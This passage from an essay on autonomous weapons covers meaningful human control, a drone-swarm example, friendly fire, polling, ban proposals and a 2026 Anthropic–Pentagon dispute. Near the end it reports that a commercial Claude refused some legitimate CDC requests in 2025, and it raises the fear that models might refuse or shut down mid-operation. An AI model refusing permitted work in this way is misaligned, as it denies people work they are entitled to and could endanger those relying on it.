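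One objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make war more likely by reducing its toll on the countries that use them. Body armour and field hospitals also reduce that toll, and nobody wants to abolish them. A robot army might also prevent a war by deterring an invader. The history of remotely controlled drones doesn't settle the matter, because it is hard to tell whether there would have been a larger war or no war without a given drone campaign. The objection isn't specific to autonomy, but better engineering strengthens it, and autonomy makes it more pressing if it lets a country fight with very few people.

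### What is meaningful human control?

Many people on both sides of these arguments agree on the need for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised, but they disagree about what it means. For example, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed definition, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. A driver who has been secretly drugged still moves the steering wheel but isn't in control in the sense that matters for blame. By analogy, people control an autonomous system only if it meets two conditions.

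Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking, which means that the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances." The test is whether the system's behaviour changes when a fact that matters to the people responsible changes. They describe a program that classified photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognises enemy tanks by the desert behind them would fail in the same way, even if its test results were good.

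The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink before driving.

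Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. The definition also allows for bad intentions, since a weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who wants to massacre civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use.

### Testing the definition on a swarm

Suppose a commander releases 20 drones into a marked area two kilometres across, with orders to attack any tank they find there in the next 30 minutes. Scouts have reported only enemy tanks in the area. The commander takes no further part unless something changes.

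| What changes after launch | What the swarm should do | With a working link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly tank platoon enters the area | Leave the platoon alone | The commander can shrink the area or recall the drones | The drones attack unless they can recognise the platoon |
| An enemy crew climbs out to surrender | Spare the crew | Someone watching the video may notice | The outcome depends on whether the software can recognise a surrender |
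| The two sides agree a ceasefire | Stop | The commander can recall the drones | The attacks go on until the time runs out |

The swarm with a working link may pass the tracking test, provided someone is watching and has time to act. The swarm without a link responds only to the reasons its designers and commander foresaw. It could still pass if they could rule out other situations in advance, perhaps over open sea with no friendly ship within reach. They can't do this on a front line where units move every few minutes. Whether the drones are under meaningful control can therefore depend on where they are used.

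Tracing requires the commander to understand the swarm, including its software's false-positive rate, and to know how many friendly tanks may turn up. If the developers passed on a misleading figure, responsibility may trace back to them instead. If the commander knew that the swarm couldn't respond to a friendly platoon and released it near one anyway, tracing succeeds but tracking fails, so someone can be blamed but the platoon is no safer.

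Other scholars would judge the swarm by simpler rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Asaro, who wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, with the lawyer Mark Roorda, who thinks proper NATO targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Asaro would reject the swarm, and Roorda might approve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon. They also write that robots that start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful control.

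The definition leaves engineers to work out what "reasonable threshold" of reliability it requires and whose reasons count when a programmer, a commander and a lawmaker disagree. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the relevant reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single action. Suppose a drone finds an enemy tank that is about to fire on a friendly platoon 80 metres away. Striking the tank may kill some of the platoon, and so may leaving it alone. If good officers could reasonably choose either, the requirement to "respond to the human reasons" doesn't determine what the drone should do, and whatever it does is hard to trace to anyone's judgement.

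### Is friendly fire by a machine a separate moral question?

Most of this debate is about enemies and civilians. The dignity argument, for instance, concerns the respect owed to an enemy. An army owes its own soldiers more, because it ordered them into danger and told them to rely on the people and equipment beside them.

Soldiers accept a high risk of death, and most know that comrades sometimes fire on the wrong people. It is less clear that they have accepted the risk from an autonomous weapon. Conscripts have agreed to very little, and volunteers usually can't refuse to serve next to a particular machine. Consent would mean more if armies told soldiers the weapon's measured error rate near friendly troops, but for most such weapons no trustworthy figure exists. The risk is also less reciprocal than between two riflemen, who endanger and protect each other and so have a reason to be careful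 that a robot lacks.

The dead soldier's family may want any of the three kinds of responsibility that Kozlovski distinguishes. Accountability means being open to blame or punishment, answerability means being able to explain why something was done, and attributability means that the act reflects someone's own values. After an ordinary friendly-fire death, a family can at least hope to hear from the person who fired. After a machine's mistake, a commander can explain why the weapon was there but perhaps not why it chose that vehicle. Good recordings would help explain the choice, but there would still be no person who decided to fire at the family's relative. Some families may not care about that, but it matters to others more than almost anything else.

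Would fewer deaths overall justify deaths that no person chose? In the earlier comparison of two units, robots raised friendly-fire deaths from one to two but cut total deaths from 21 to 12. If each unit has 100 soldiers who all face the same risk, the robots cut each soldier's chance of dying from 21% to 12%. Every soldier would have good reason to prefer the robots, even knowing that they double the risk of dying by friendly fire.

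But suppose only the 10 soldiers who work right beside the robots are exposed to friendly fire. On average, the enemy kills one of them and the robots kill two, so their risk is 30%, compared with 21% without robots. The other 90 have a risk of 10%. The total is still 12 deaths, but the army has made most of the unit safer by putting a few soldiers in more danger. It could rotate soldiers through the dangerous positions or ask for volunteers. Armies have always given some soldiers more dangerous jobs than others, so the arrangement isn't necessarily unjust, but whether it is fair depends on more than the total number of deaths.

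It probably matters less than it first seems that nobody chose these deaths, because nobody means to kill a comrade in ordinary friendly fire either. Unlike a machine, though, a person who fires by mistake was at least trying to find out who was there and could have been persuaded to stop.

### What officers and the public think

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask in general terms. In a 28-country Ipsos poll from late 2020, about three in five respondents opposed their use and about one in five supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and more than half worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, so its wording warrants some caution.

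The opposition softens when the question includes a reason for using the weapons. Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more supportive if the weapons would protect US troops or if other countries were developing them. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that Americans' views depended strongly on whether they thought the machine made more errors than a human-operated weapon, but found only limited evidence that concern for dignity drove their opposition. If that holds elsewhere, better engineering could win over much of the public, though public opinion can't settle whether the dignity argument is sound.

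Surveys of soldiers are scarcer than surveys of the public. Charli Carpenter's 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans found that people with military ties were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, but such a sample includes few serving troops. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed trainee officers in Australia and reported in 2020 that many were hesitant to deploy alongside lethal autonomous robots. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, found in 2023 that senior officers at American war colleges may support using AI-enabled weapons that they don't trust. Further research could examine whether this distrust makes officers supervise the weapons more carefully, or whether they feel obliged to use them because the enemy will.

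### Ban, limits or existing law?

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and on any that target people. It would allow others within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and would require human supervision and a way to intervene and switch the weapon off. The ban on targeting people would help friendly infantry, because no army bound by the treaty could send a machine to target people near them. It would do little for friendly tank crews, because it doesn't cover weapons that target objects such as tanks.

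Human Rights Watch called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It now supports a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), it argued that neither criminal nor civil law would reliably hold commanders or manufacturers responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine.

The United States has opposed a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that automated targeting could reduce civilian deaths, for example by making weapons more precise and relieving soldiers of the need to fire at once in self-defence. This argument is close to Arkin's and has the same weakness, since several of the benefits don't require the machine to choose the target. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient.

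Opponents of a ban also point out that inspectors would struggle to verify it when the banned and permitted versions of a drone differ only in their software, and that the countries most likely to cheat would gain an advantage. Supporters can cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which made mines less respectable even in some countries that never joined. But several European countries moved to leave that treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack, which suggests that a ban is weakest when countries most want the weapon.

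### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon were in dispute over whether a company that supplies military AI may limit how it is used. Anthropic had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

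Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on engineering grounds. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He said the company would not knowingly put American troops and civilians at risk, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve reliability.

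The government objected on grounds of authority. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

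Both sides have a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president but not a software company, and a supplier doesn't know the conditions of each battle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which objects to a "private veto over lawful operations". But requiring operations to be lawful does little to protect the soldiers next to the weapon, because the law of war doesn't cover friendly fire and the Pentagon writes its own safety rules. A commander could therefore lawfully use a weapon that is too unreliable for soldiers to stand beside safely, and its manufacturer may know more about its errors than the commander does.

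Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagree about what the company asked for. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions are the military's job and that the two restrictions concern broad areas of use. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

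According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and struck down one designation and the government-wide ban. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation.

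Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it. That addresses the fear of a remote kill switch, but a model can also refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Soldiers could die if a model controlling their covering fire refused in the same way. The Pentagon can test each model for refusals before use, but such tests would miss a refusal that only an unusual battle would trigger.

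Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, judging by three earlier cases. The case was still open in late November. Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
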